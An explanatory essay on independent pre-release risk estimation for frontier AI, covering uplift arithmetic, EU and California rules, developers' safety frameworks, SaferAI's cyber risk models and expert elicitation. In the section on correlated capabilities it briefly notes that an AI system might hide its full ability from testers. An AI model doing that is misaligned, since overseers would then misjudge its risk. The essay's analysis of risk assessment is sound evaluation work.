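# Independent Risk and Impact Estimates for Frontier AI Systems Before Release

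## What an independent estimate before release is

A pre-release estimate of a frontier AI system's effects gives their likelihood and size once people can use the system, along with the uncertainty in those figures. Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer, the company that builds the system and decides on its release, usually forms some judgement of this kind itself. An estimate is independent when the developer does not control the estimator, the person or body that makes it, and cannot reward or punish what the estimator finds.

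Estimates are easy to confuse with test results, which are much more common. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do and yields a score, such as breaking into a practice computer network in six of ten attempts. An estimate for the same model might be that its release will add about $20 million a year to the damage from criminal break-ins, with a plausible range of $10 million to $40 million. Because the estimate covers what happens after a particular release, and not just how the model performs under test conditions, it also depends on how many criminals will use the system, what they could have done without it, and how well their targets defend themselves.

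A model can therefore have one capability score but several very different risk estimates, depending on how it is released. A developer might have to choose between giving fifty vetted security firms access and letting anyone download the model, and the score is the same for both options. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. They argue that a capability test can establish that an ability exists, but not how much risk the system poses in absolute terms or whether the proposed safeguards are proportionate to that risk.

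### Risk, baseline and uplift

Safety engineers define risk by two quantities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take the definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety standards: the probability of harm and its severity. In the simplest case one multiplies them. For the break-ins,

expected yearly damage = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

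Suppose (the figures are invented) that criminals make 200 attempts a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The baseline, which is the expected damage without the new system, is then $20 million a year. If the release raises the number of attempts to 250 and the success rate to 8%, expected damage rises to $40 million. The uplift, which is the increase the system causes, is $20 million. If the new success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 12%, the uplift ranges from $10 million to $40 million. The score of six in ten helps estimate only the change in success rate from 5% to 8%, and only after somebody has judged how success against a practice network carries over to real companies with staff watching their systems.

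A certain loss of $20 million and a 1% chance of losing $2 billion have the same expected value, but few people would treat them alike. An estimate meant to guide a release therefore needs to include the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. "Without the new system" could mean a world with no AI, a world with the models already on sale, or a world in which a competitor releases something equally capable next month. Against the last baseline, almost any single release looks harmless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasoning in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these policies, if another company has already released a comparably dangerous system without equivalent safeguards, the developer may regard its own contribution as small and relax its requirements.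 Every developer could argue this way in turn while total harm kept rising. The European Union's AI Office has told companies to keep such "marginal-risk" clauses for exceptional circumstances and to pair them with safeguards, according to CADE's report on a July 2026 meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Baselines are also getting harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks that clearly did not involve AI to become scarce as attackers use AI routinely, so estimators may have to recruit participants and measure uplift directly.

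Impact is a broader concept than risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Guide 51 with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. An impact estimate for the break-in example would count the attacks that defenders prevent with the same system. It would also include diffuse changes that involve no incident, such as firms hiring fewer junior programmers, where the baseline is itself a forecast of the labour market. A developer deciding whether to release a system presumably wants all of this information, since a small risk may not be worth taking for a trivial benefit. But the methods mostly estimate harm. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job displacement.

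### From inputs to a decision

Producing and using an estimate involves, in order, inputs, assumptions, a model, a number and a decision. "Model" here means a risk model, a causal path from an AI capability to a harm with a figure attached to each step. The formula above is a very small risk model. A published six-step method uses scenarios, expert judgement and simulation to build much larger ones. Different people supply these five parts, and outsiders can inspect some far more easily than others.

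| Link | In the break-in example | Who supplies it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Test scores, past incidents, expert judgements, planned safeguards | The developer for scores and safeguards; public records and experts for the rest | Public records freely; scores and safeguards only with access to the system |
| Assumptions | The choice of baseline; how far test success carries over to real targets | The estimator, partly from the developer's account of the release | Whatever the estimator writes down |
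| Model | Attempts × success rate × damage | The estimator | All of it, if the estimator publishes it |
| Number | $20 million, range $10–40 million | The estimator | The arithmetic at once; the accuracy only after release, and then in part |
| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or withhold | The developer | Whether the developer kept to its own stated rule, if the rule is precise |

An estimator can analyze the evidence independently and still depend on the developer for test results and accurate descriptions of safeguards. If the developer tested the model half-heartedly, or described safeguards that it later left out, careful calculation will not make the estimate reliable. This is one reason some outside evaluators now seek to work as embedded evaluators, with access to systems and staff similar to an employee's.

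The assumptions deserve as much suspicion as the inputs. In the example, if the estimator assumes that the release will attract no new criminals, attempts stay at 200 and the estimated uplift is $12 million. The other assumption gave $20 million from the same test of the same model. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which assumption produced it.

Checking the number against events is harder still. If there are hundreds of break-ins a year, people can eventually compare the forecast with the outcome, though it may be unclear which attacks AI contributed to. If the estimate is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, ten years without one would hardly show whether it was good or wrong by a factor of five. Confidence in such an estimate has to come from the earlier links in the chain.

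### What current rules ask for

The most explicit duty to estimate risk is in the EU's AI Act, which places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way of complying. It is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed it as an adequate means of showing compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. The experts who led the drafting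 of that chapter assumed it would bind about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* separates modelling risks from estimating them. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to model each systemic risk, building on scenarios of how the harm could occur. Measure 3.4 commits them to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". Both measures call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define what those methods are, and they find no consensus among researchers.

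A signatory may choose from a broad range of formats, including a score in words ("moderate", "critical"), a matrix that pairs a probability such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high", a matrix of percentage and euro ranges, a probability distribution, or another adequate format. An outsider could in principle test percentage and euro ranges against later events, but it is hard to see what event would show that "moderate" was wrong.

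The Code then loosely ties the decision to the analysis. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and they must add a safety margin to account for factors such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the Code has them judge acceptability by tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and adding risk estimates to those tiers is optional. A company must therefore produce an estimate and take it into account, but the limit it has promised not to exceed can still be defined by capabilities alone.

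The AI Office receives a report with the risk estimates, the modelling results, all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. It can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report in the meantime. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. Independent evaluators help test models, and a signatory that used none must justify this, but the signatory still produces the estimate itself. Samwald and colleagues provide for a regulator who can examine a developer's estimate, but not for an independent estimate.

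California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires less. It became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025). The enacted text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach several matters, including capability thresholds and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". At or before each release, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. On a plain reading, a developer that involved no third party complies by disclosing that fact.

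The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets numerical thresholds for severity but does not require a probability. The single-incident condition also excludes a long run of small frauds, however large their total. The definition does contain a baseline of sorts, because it leaves out information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Information that a rival's chatbot already provides therefore still counts, unless it is also available from such a source.

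A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which never became law, would have subjected developers' risk assessments and safeguards to third-party auditing, according to another Assembly analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may end up acting only on fairly egregious conduct. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. When the evidence supports a wide range of estimates, a developer could well publish one from the optimistic end without breaking this rule.

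### Capability thresholds and the twelve frameworks

Both sets of rules build on safety frameworks, which developers were already writing. These are policies on how a company will manage catastrophic risks, and twelve companies published them after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Most set capability thresholds, meaning that the company will apply certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. A risk threshold would instead state the largest probability of a given harm that the company will accept.

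There is a reasonable case for testing whether a model crosses a capability threshold instead of estimating the probability of catastrophe. Evaluators can test for a capability today, and a second team with access can repeat the test, whereas a probability of catastrophe depends on assumptions about criminals, defenders and release plans on which experts disagree widely. However, whoever sets the threshold still decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders cannot see that decision.

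Stelling and colleagues, all then working at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. These low scores need careful interpretation, because the criteria adapt practices from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries, and the team calls them aspirational. The scores also cover only written commitments, so a company that has good practices but documents few of them does badly. The team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which a third version replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has a stake in the results, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and its staff develop the kind of quantitative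 risk modelling that the criteria reward. The team published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%; the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. In its framework, Meta commits to mapping causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome and describes threat scenarios, including the fully automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI help into five concrete steps. None of the twelve companies assigns a probability or a severity to a risk model. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but not of the pathways that lead to them. NVIDIA's scoring formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but has no evident connection to any scenario. Only Anthropic's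 framework mentions independent validation of threat models, and that validation concerns the model's security against theft. All twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

No framework expresses the risk the company will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's comes fairly close on severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability that the company would accept. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds of any kind, and phrases like "meaningful uplift" generally have no figure attached. An independent estimator who concluded, on excellent evidence, that a release carried a 0.5% yearly chance of harm on that scale would find no published limit in these frameworks to compare it with.

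## Risk models that turn capabilities into expected harm

To estimate a yearly chance of catastrophe or a loss in dollars, an estimator has to get from what a model can do in a test to the harm it will cause people. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out six steps for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which scored the twelve developers' frameworks, and they developed the method on cyber attacks before publishing it in December 2025. They hope the same steps will work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but don't claim this for diffuse changes like those in the labour market.

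The method takes the formula from the break-in example and splits attempts into two factors, which makes four in all:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

Actors are the people or groups who try this kind of attack. Murray and colleagues count them separately because AI can raise the number of attempts both by drawing in people who used to lack the skill and by letting existing criminals work faster. An estimator may have decent evidence about one effect and none about the other.

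### The six steps

Estimators can't model every attack, so they first choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. For cyber attacks, combining existing lists of all three gives 560 possibilities. Estimators drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to make easier.

The second step breaks each scenario into the four factors, and usually breaks the probability of success down further. A ransomware gang, which encrypts a company's files and demands payment to unlock them, has to get into the network, spread through it and encrypt the files. If the chances are 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the attack succeeds 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). Finer divisions give experts narrower questions and let the estimator match each step to a relevant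 test. But, as the team acknowledges, a list of specific routes into a network will leave some out. An expert who instead estimates how often gangs get in can draw on knowledge of outcomes, including those from unlisted routes. Experts who answer many narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, so the product of their answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

Third, the estimator sets a baseline by giving every factor a value for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. The estimator draws these values from incident reports, case histories and historical rates, then has a specialist review them. To test whether such reviews work, the SaferAI team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to one reviewer. He objected to all three falsified values. This is encouraging for catching gross errors,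 but one reviewer and three planted mistakes are weak evidence that the other nine values were right.

In the fourth step, the estimator picks an indicator for each factor. An indicator is a measurable property of an AI system that can stand in for the system's effect on attackers. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. It considers trials of people working with and without AI more comprehensive, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one model, which a better one soon replaces. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the steps of the attack, and current systems must still fail many of them, or the benchmark can't distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones.

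The fifth step connects the indicators to the factors. Experts consider a hypothetical AI system that can reliably solve a certain task but nothing harder, and estimate the value the factor would take if attackers had that system. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the estimator draws a curve through the answers. When a developer finishes a new model, one can use its benchmark score to read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. But the curve rests on the experts' judgement, because there is no data on, for example, how many more companies a gang can extort once its AI system can solve a particular task.

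Finally, the estimator combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from its range of plausible values, multiplies the drawn values together, records the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

### A worked example with points and with ranges

In an example with invented figures, twenty gangs each attempt five ransomware attacks a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. A developer then releases an AI system that helps the gangs a little with everything.

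| Factor | Baseline | With the AI system | Increase | 90% range with the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 | 15 to 42 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 | 3 to 12 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 | 7.5% to 30% |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2.2m | × 1.1 | $0.73m to $6.6m |
| Expected yearly damage | $20m | $49.5m | × 2.475 | from simulation |

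The uplift is $29.5 million a year. Because the increases multiply, expected damage rose about two and a half times even though no factor rose by more than half. The new probability of success could also come from small changes, such as the gang's chances at the three steps going from 50%, 50% and 40% to 60%, 50% and 50%.

An estimator would not know any of these values exactly, so suppose they give each factor a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and treat the value in the third column as equally likely to be too high or too low. The calculation below uses log-normal distributions, in which a doubling is as likely as a halving. SaferAI's models use beta distributions and a variant called PERT, which keep values within fixed bounds, but the conclusion is much the same.

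If the factors vary independently, a large simulation gives a median of $49.5 million, as before, with 90% of draws between about $10 million and $235 million. The average is higher, at $78 million, because a draw can exceed the median by hundreds of millions but can't fall below zero. About 23% of draws exceed $100 million, and about 17% fall below the old $20 million baseline. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give a range of $2.5 million to $990 million, which is much too wide here because all four factors would have to be extreme at once.

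A decision-maker can use this result to apply a rule such as "no more than a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $100 million." That rule would block the release, even though the single figure of $49.5 million is well below the limit. But simulation only works out what the experts' ranges imply, without adding any knowledge of criminals. If those ranges are too narrow, the result will be too narrow as well.

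The ranges in SaferAI's models also reflect only uncertainty about long-run averages, not how much losses vary by chance from year to year. If most attacks cost $1 million but one in ten thousand costs $10 billion, half the expected loss comes from the rare attacks, which experts who think about typical cases will tend to miss. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk when losses are distributed like this, and they would model the extreme cases separately.

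### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the six steps to nine scenarios. It graded the attackers on a scale by the research organisation RAND, from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. It divided the attacks into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the non-profit MITRE sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics.

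| Attacker level | Target | Attack | Expected damage with AI of October 2025, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails and payment fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals | Higher |
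| 3 | Firms with money or valuable data | Flooding online services with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls | Higher |
| 5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage | Lower |

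Two benchmarks supplied all the indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The "AI of October 2025" in the table stands for systems that had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The team also estimated damage at saturation, the point where an AI system can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Expected damage rose substantially again, as did the uncertainty. For instance, AI estimators that explained their figures for sabotage of large facilities wrote that the systems of the day could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system that could saturate the benchmarks probably could.

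In some scenarios AI increased harm mostly by adding attackers, and in others mostly by making attacks more likely to succeed. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI did not consistently favour amateurs or experts. The paired scenarios tested whether AI lets criminals move up to larger victims, and their results conflicted. For ransomware, more attackers targeted small firms, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, attackers shifted towards larger facilities, especially at saturation, but successful attacks on those facilities grew more slowly than attacks on small ones.

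How much weight these patterns deserve depends on who supplied the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the one scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, the humans predicted much larger increases, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

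The two falls in expected damage are also suspicious. The AI estimators attributed them to the tools of the time, which could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found a second cause. The baselines often had long tails of very costly outcomes, and the AI estimators tended to replace these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the invented example, suppose the baseline damage per success has a middle value of $2 million and a 90% range from $0.67 million to $6 million, which gives an average of $2.5 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes attacks more damaging might raise the middle value to $2.2 million but give a range of only $1.8 million to $2.6 million. The average then drops to $2.2 million, and the model shows AI reducing the damage.

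The team recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but considers the results useful for setting priorities and seeing the direction of change. Even the direction should be read with some care, because the width of a range can reverse it. The estimates are for the systems of October 2025. A reader can look up a newer model on the same curves, but once a model solves all the tasks, any more capable model would get the same estimate.

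### Capabilities that rise together

The simulation above treated the number of attempts and the probability of success as independent, but AI capabilities are not independent of each other. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Jackson and colleagues call the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified".

Positive correlation raises the expected product even if the average of each factor stays the same. For two factors X and Y,

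average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y,

and the covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to turn out weak or strong in criminals' hands. If weak, it leads to 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success, and if strong, to 200 attempts with a 20% chance. The averages are 150 attempts and 15%, which multiply to 22.5 successful attacks. But the two possible outcomes are 10 successes and 40, and their average is 25. At $2.2 million each, expected damage is $55 million instead of $49.5 million.

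The effect is much larger with four factors and wide ranges. The next table shows the results of repeating the simulation with the same invented ranges and changing only the correlation. The correlation here is between the logarithms of the factors.

| Correlation between each pair of factors | Average | 90% range | Chance that expected damage exceeds $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $78m | $10m to $235m | 23% |
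| 0.5 | $142m | $4.5m to $540m | 31% |
| 1 | $260m | $2.5m to $990m | 35% |

The middle result is $49.5 million in every row, so an estimator who reports only that figure will never notice the problem. Reporting the average instead could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three.

SaferAI's cyber risk models avoid part of this error. Every factor depends on a benchmark score, so a more capable AI system raises several of them together, and each draw takes all its values from a single expert, so a pessimist's high figures stay together. The risk models miss other dependencies, such as the link between success and recruitment, since more criminals will presumably try an attack that has started to work. They also leave out the possibility that testers failed to bring out an AI system's full ability, through lack of effort or because the system hid it, which would make every factor too low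 at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this failure, once included, would outweigh any other parameter.

An estimate that assumes the factors are independent can also be too high. If companies tighten their security when attacks become frequent, for example, success rates fall as attempts rise. An estimator could in principle specify every correlation, but Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have forty-five. Experts would mostly have to guess the correlation for each pair.

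### Missing scenarios and static defenders

The nine scenarios cover a small part of what criminals could do with AI. Murray and colleagues kept narrowing each one so they could estimate it, and they ended up without a figure for total cyber risk, which someone deciding on a release would most want. Their selection also favours attacks that have happened before. An entirely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero actors and zero attempts, so the estimator has nothing to multiply and must invent absolute numbers without a precedent. The team's example is unskilled hackers sabotaging the control systems of a uranium plant.

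Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such estimates are more useful for showing that total risk exceeds a limit, which a single scenario can establish regardless of what the estimator left out, than for showing that it stays below one. Even if nine scenarios together stay below the limit, those left out could push the total above it.

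Other simplifications push the estimate up, so calling it a "lower bound" is only partly right. The cyber risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and modify. The team justifies this by arguing that determined attackers can currently defeat most safeguards, and suggests that later risk models multiply the uplift by the probability of getting access. In the invented example, a 40% probability would reduce the expected uplift from $29.5 million to $11.8 million.

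The models also hold defences constant. If the gangs' targets used AI to patch their software and this lowered the probability of success from 15% to 12%, expected damage with the AI system would be $39.6 million. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That is plausible for the first months after a release, but less so the longer the forecast runs. An estimator could add defenders' responses as further factors, which would require more guesses, or keep the model simple and redo it often. Participants at the workshop doubted that the small number of people doing this work could keep up.

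### Bayesian networks, bands and safety cases

Multiplying the factors together suits an attack with only one route. For more complicated attacks, SaferAI arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. The network multiplies the probabilities when an attacker needs every step. When either of two routes is enough and the attacker can try both, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. If the attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving an employee and a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw in the website, the chance of getting in is 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). The formula can include a "leak", a small probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which again lowers the estimate.

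Jackson and colleagues compare this with another proposal, by Jackson and others, which starts from a risk threshold rather than an attack. It uses a Bayesian network, with defensive measures included as nodes, to estimate whether a system's overall effect crosses the threshold and should trigger a pause or an audit. It therefore deals better with the problem of static defenders, but arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so it cannot represent attackers and defenders continually responding to each other. The network also quickly becomes laborious to specify, because a node with ten yes-or-no influences may need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination.

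Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that anyone can justify precise probabilities for unprecedented events. They ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, which may span a factor of ten. To find hazards, assessors trace what each of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and available tools could lead to, and also work backwards from possible harms. This addresses the problem of missing scenarios more directly than SaferAI's selection of well-known attacks does, although Murray and colleagues object that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

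Bands this wide reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, but they can hide the change in expected harm that a release decision is about. In the invented example, $20 million and $49.5 million both fall between $10 million and $100 million, so an assessor using tenfold bands would report no change. A band is probably as much as anyone can support for a rare catastrophe, where experts differ by factors of a hundred, but for frequent crimes it discards information.

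A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers have assigned probabilities to the claims in these arguments, but small doubts about each claim add up. If an argument needs 20 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is only 82% likely. Being 99% sure of the conclusion requires being about 99.95% sure of every claim. Assuming that failures are independent can also understate the risk. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both. Murray and colleagues admit that their own method shares some of these difficulties, yet believe that ranges and simulation still allow high-confidence conclusions. This seems optimistic, since simulation cannot remove the uncertainty in its inputs.

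*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI paper, argues that safety cases can't replace risk models because people write safety cases to support a particular claim, not to find every way harm could occur. It proposes using the results of risk models as evidence within safety cases. This is sensible, provided that the safety case also reports what the risk model left out.

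### False precision and the record elsewhere

A figure such as $49.5 million looks like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than the guesses behind it justify. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about this, since a more detailed model can create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Other industries have faced the same objection for decades, and their experience provides evidence for and against it.

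The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine from the chances of component failures. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Although its probabilities were disputed, the study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important dangers at a time when regulators concentrated on the rupture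 of a large pipe.

The number appears to have been too low. By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. This is a rough test, because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Three of the five meltdowns also had a single cause, the tsunami at Fukushima. A calculation that treated neighbouring reactors as independent would have rated three meltdowns at one site as almost impossible.

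After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been.

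Both groups gave numbers, so stating a risk as a number evidently doesn't make it reliable, but they arrived at their numbers differently. Feynman cited a record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which about 1 in 25 had failed, and he judged that great care might bring the failure rate of solid rockets somewhat below 1 in 100. The managers had argued that the Shuttle's reliability must be close to perfect because it carried people. Their figure of 1 in 100,000 was still easier to challenge than "very safe" would have been, because Feynman could point out that it meant launching a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one.

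Murray and colleagues defend their own numbers in much the same way. They argue that publishing specific values lets experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimate together. Someone who thinks 15% is too high for the gangs' success rate can change it to 12%, see the result fall to $39.6 million, and argue about that one factor. A definite prediction can also turn out to be wrong. If a model implies that damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses do not change, the modellers have to explain the difference.

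This is a good reply to the objection that numbers are worse than words, but a weaker one to the objection that people will rely on the numbers too early. Reactor engineers could consult failure records for pumps and valves, and NASA's engineers could draw on thousands of earlier flights. Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can break a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. In all five older industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, from nuclear power to finance, safety rules also combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events, and current AI systems are too opaque to support such guarantees.

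Critics can also dispute individual assumptions only if somebody has written them down in a form others can follow. The Lewis group complained that it had great difficulty tracing individual calculations through the Reactor Safety Study, even though the whole study was in print. A critic who reads a table of four factors can challenge each of them without noticing that the table omits the correlation between them, or an attack that nobody modelled.

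## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for probabilities

SaferAI's cyber models rely on judgement to connect benchmark scores with harm, because no records link the two. Murray and colleagues would ideally measure the connection in controlled trials, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking a defence ministry. They therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The nuclear industry has long used it where there are few records of failures.

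The structure matters because experts who simply meet and agree on a figure tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi study. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again without meeting. IDEA lets them talk between the two rounds.

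Each expert first answers in private. A question might be how many attacks a ransomware gang would attempt each year if its AI system could reliably solve a certain hacking task but nothing harder. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the true value is within the range. If the answers are 4, 10, 6 and 80%, the estimator fits a curve that puts 80% of the probability between 4 and 10. The same range with only 50% confidence would give a much wider curve. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

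The experts then compare their estimates and reasons. They don't have to agree, but they may discover that they pictured different attacks, or that one of them knows something the others don't. In SaferAI's version, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning. Afterwards, each expert revises their estimates in private, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

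Finally, the estimator combines the revised answers, and the choice of method can change the result greatly. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the ordinary average is 1.3%, mostly because of the 5% answer. SaferAI picks one expert at random for each draw of its simulation, so its expected damage behaves like the ordinary average. Other studies report medians, which ignore how extreme the outliers are. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a third method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. An estimator should choose the method before seeing the answers, to avoid picking the one that gives a convenient result.

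### Nine experts and one ransomware model

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors in the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 sets of figures per round. Murray and colleagues say a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. To save effort, they skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

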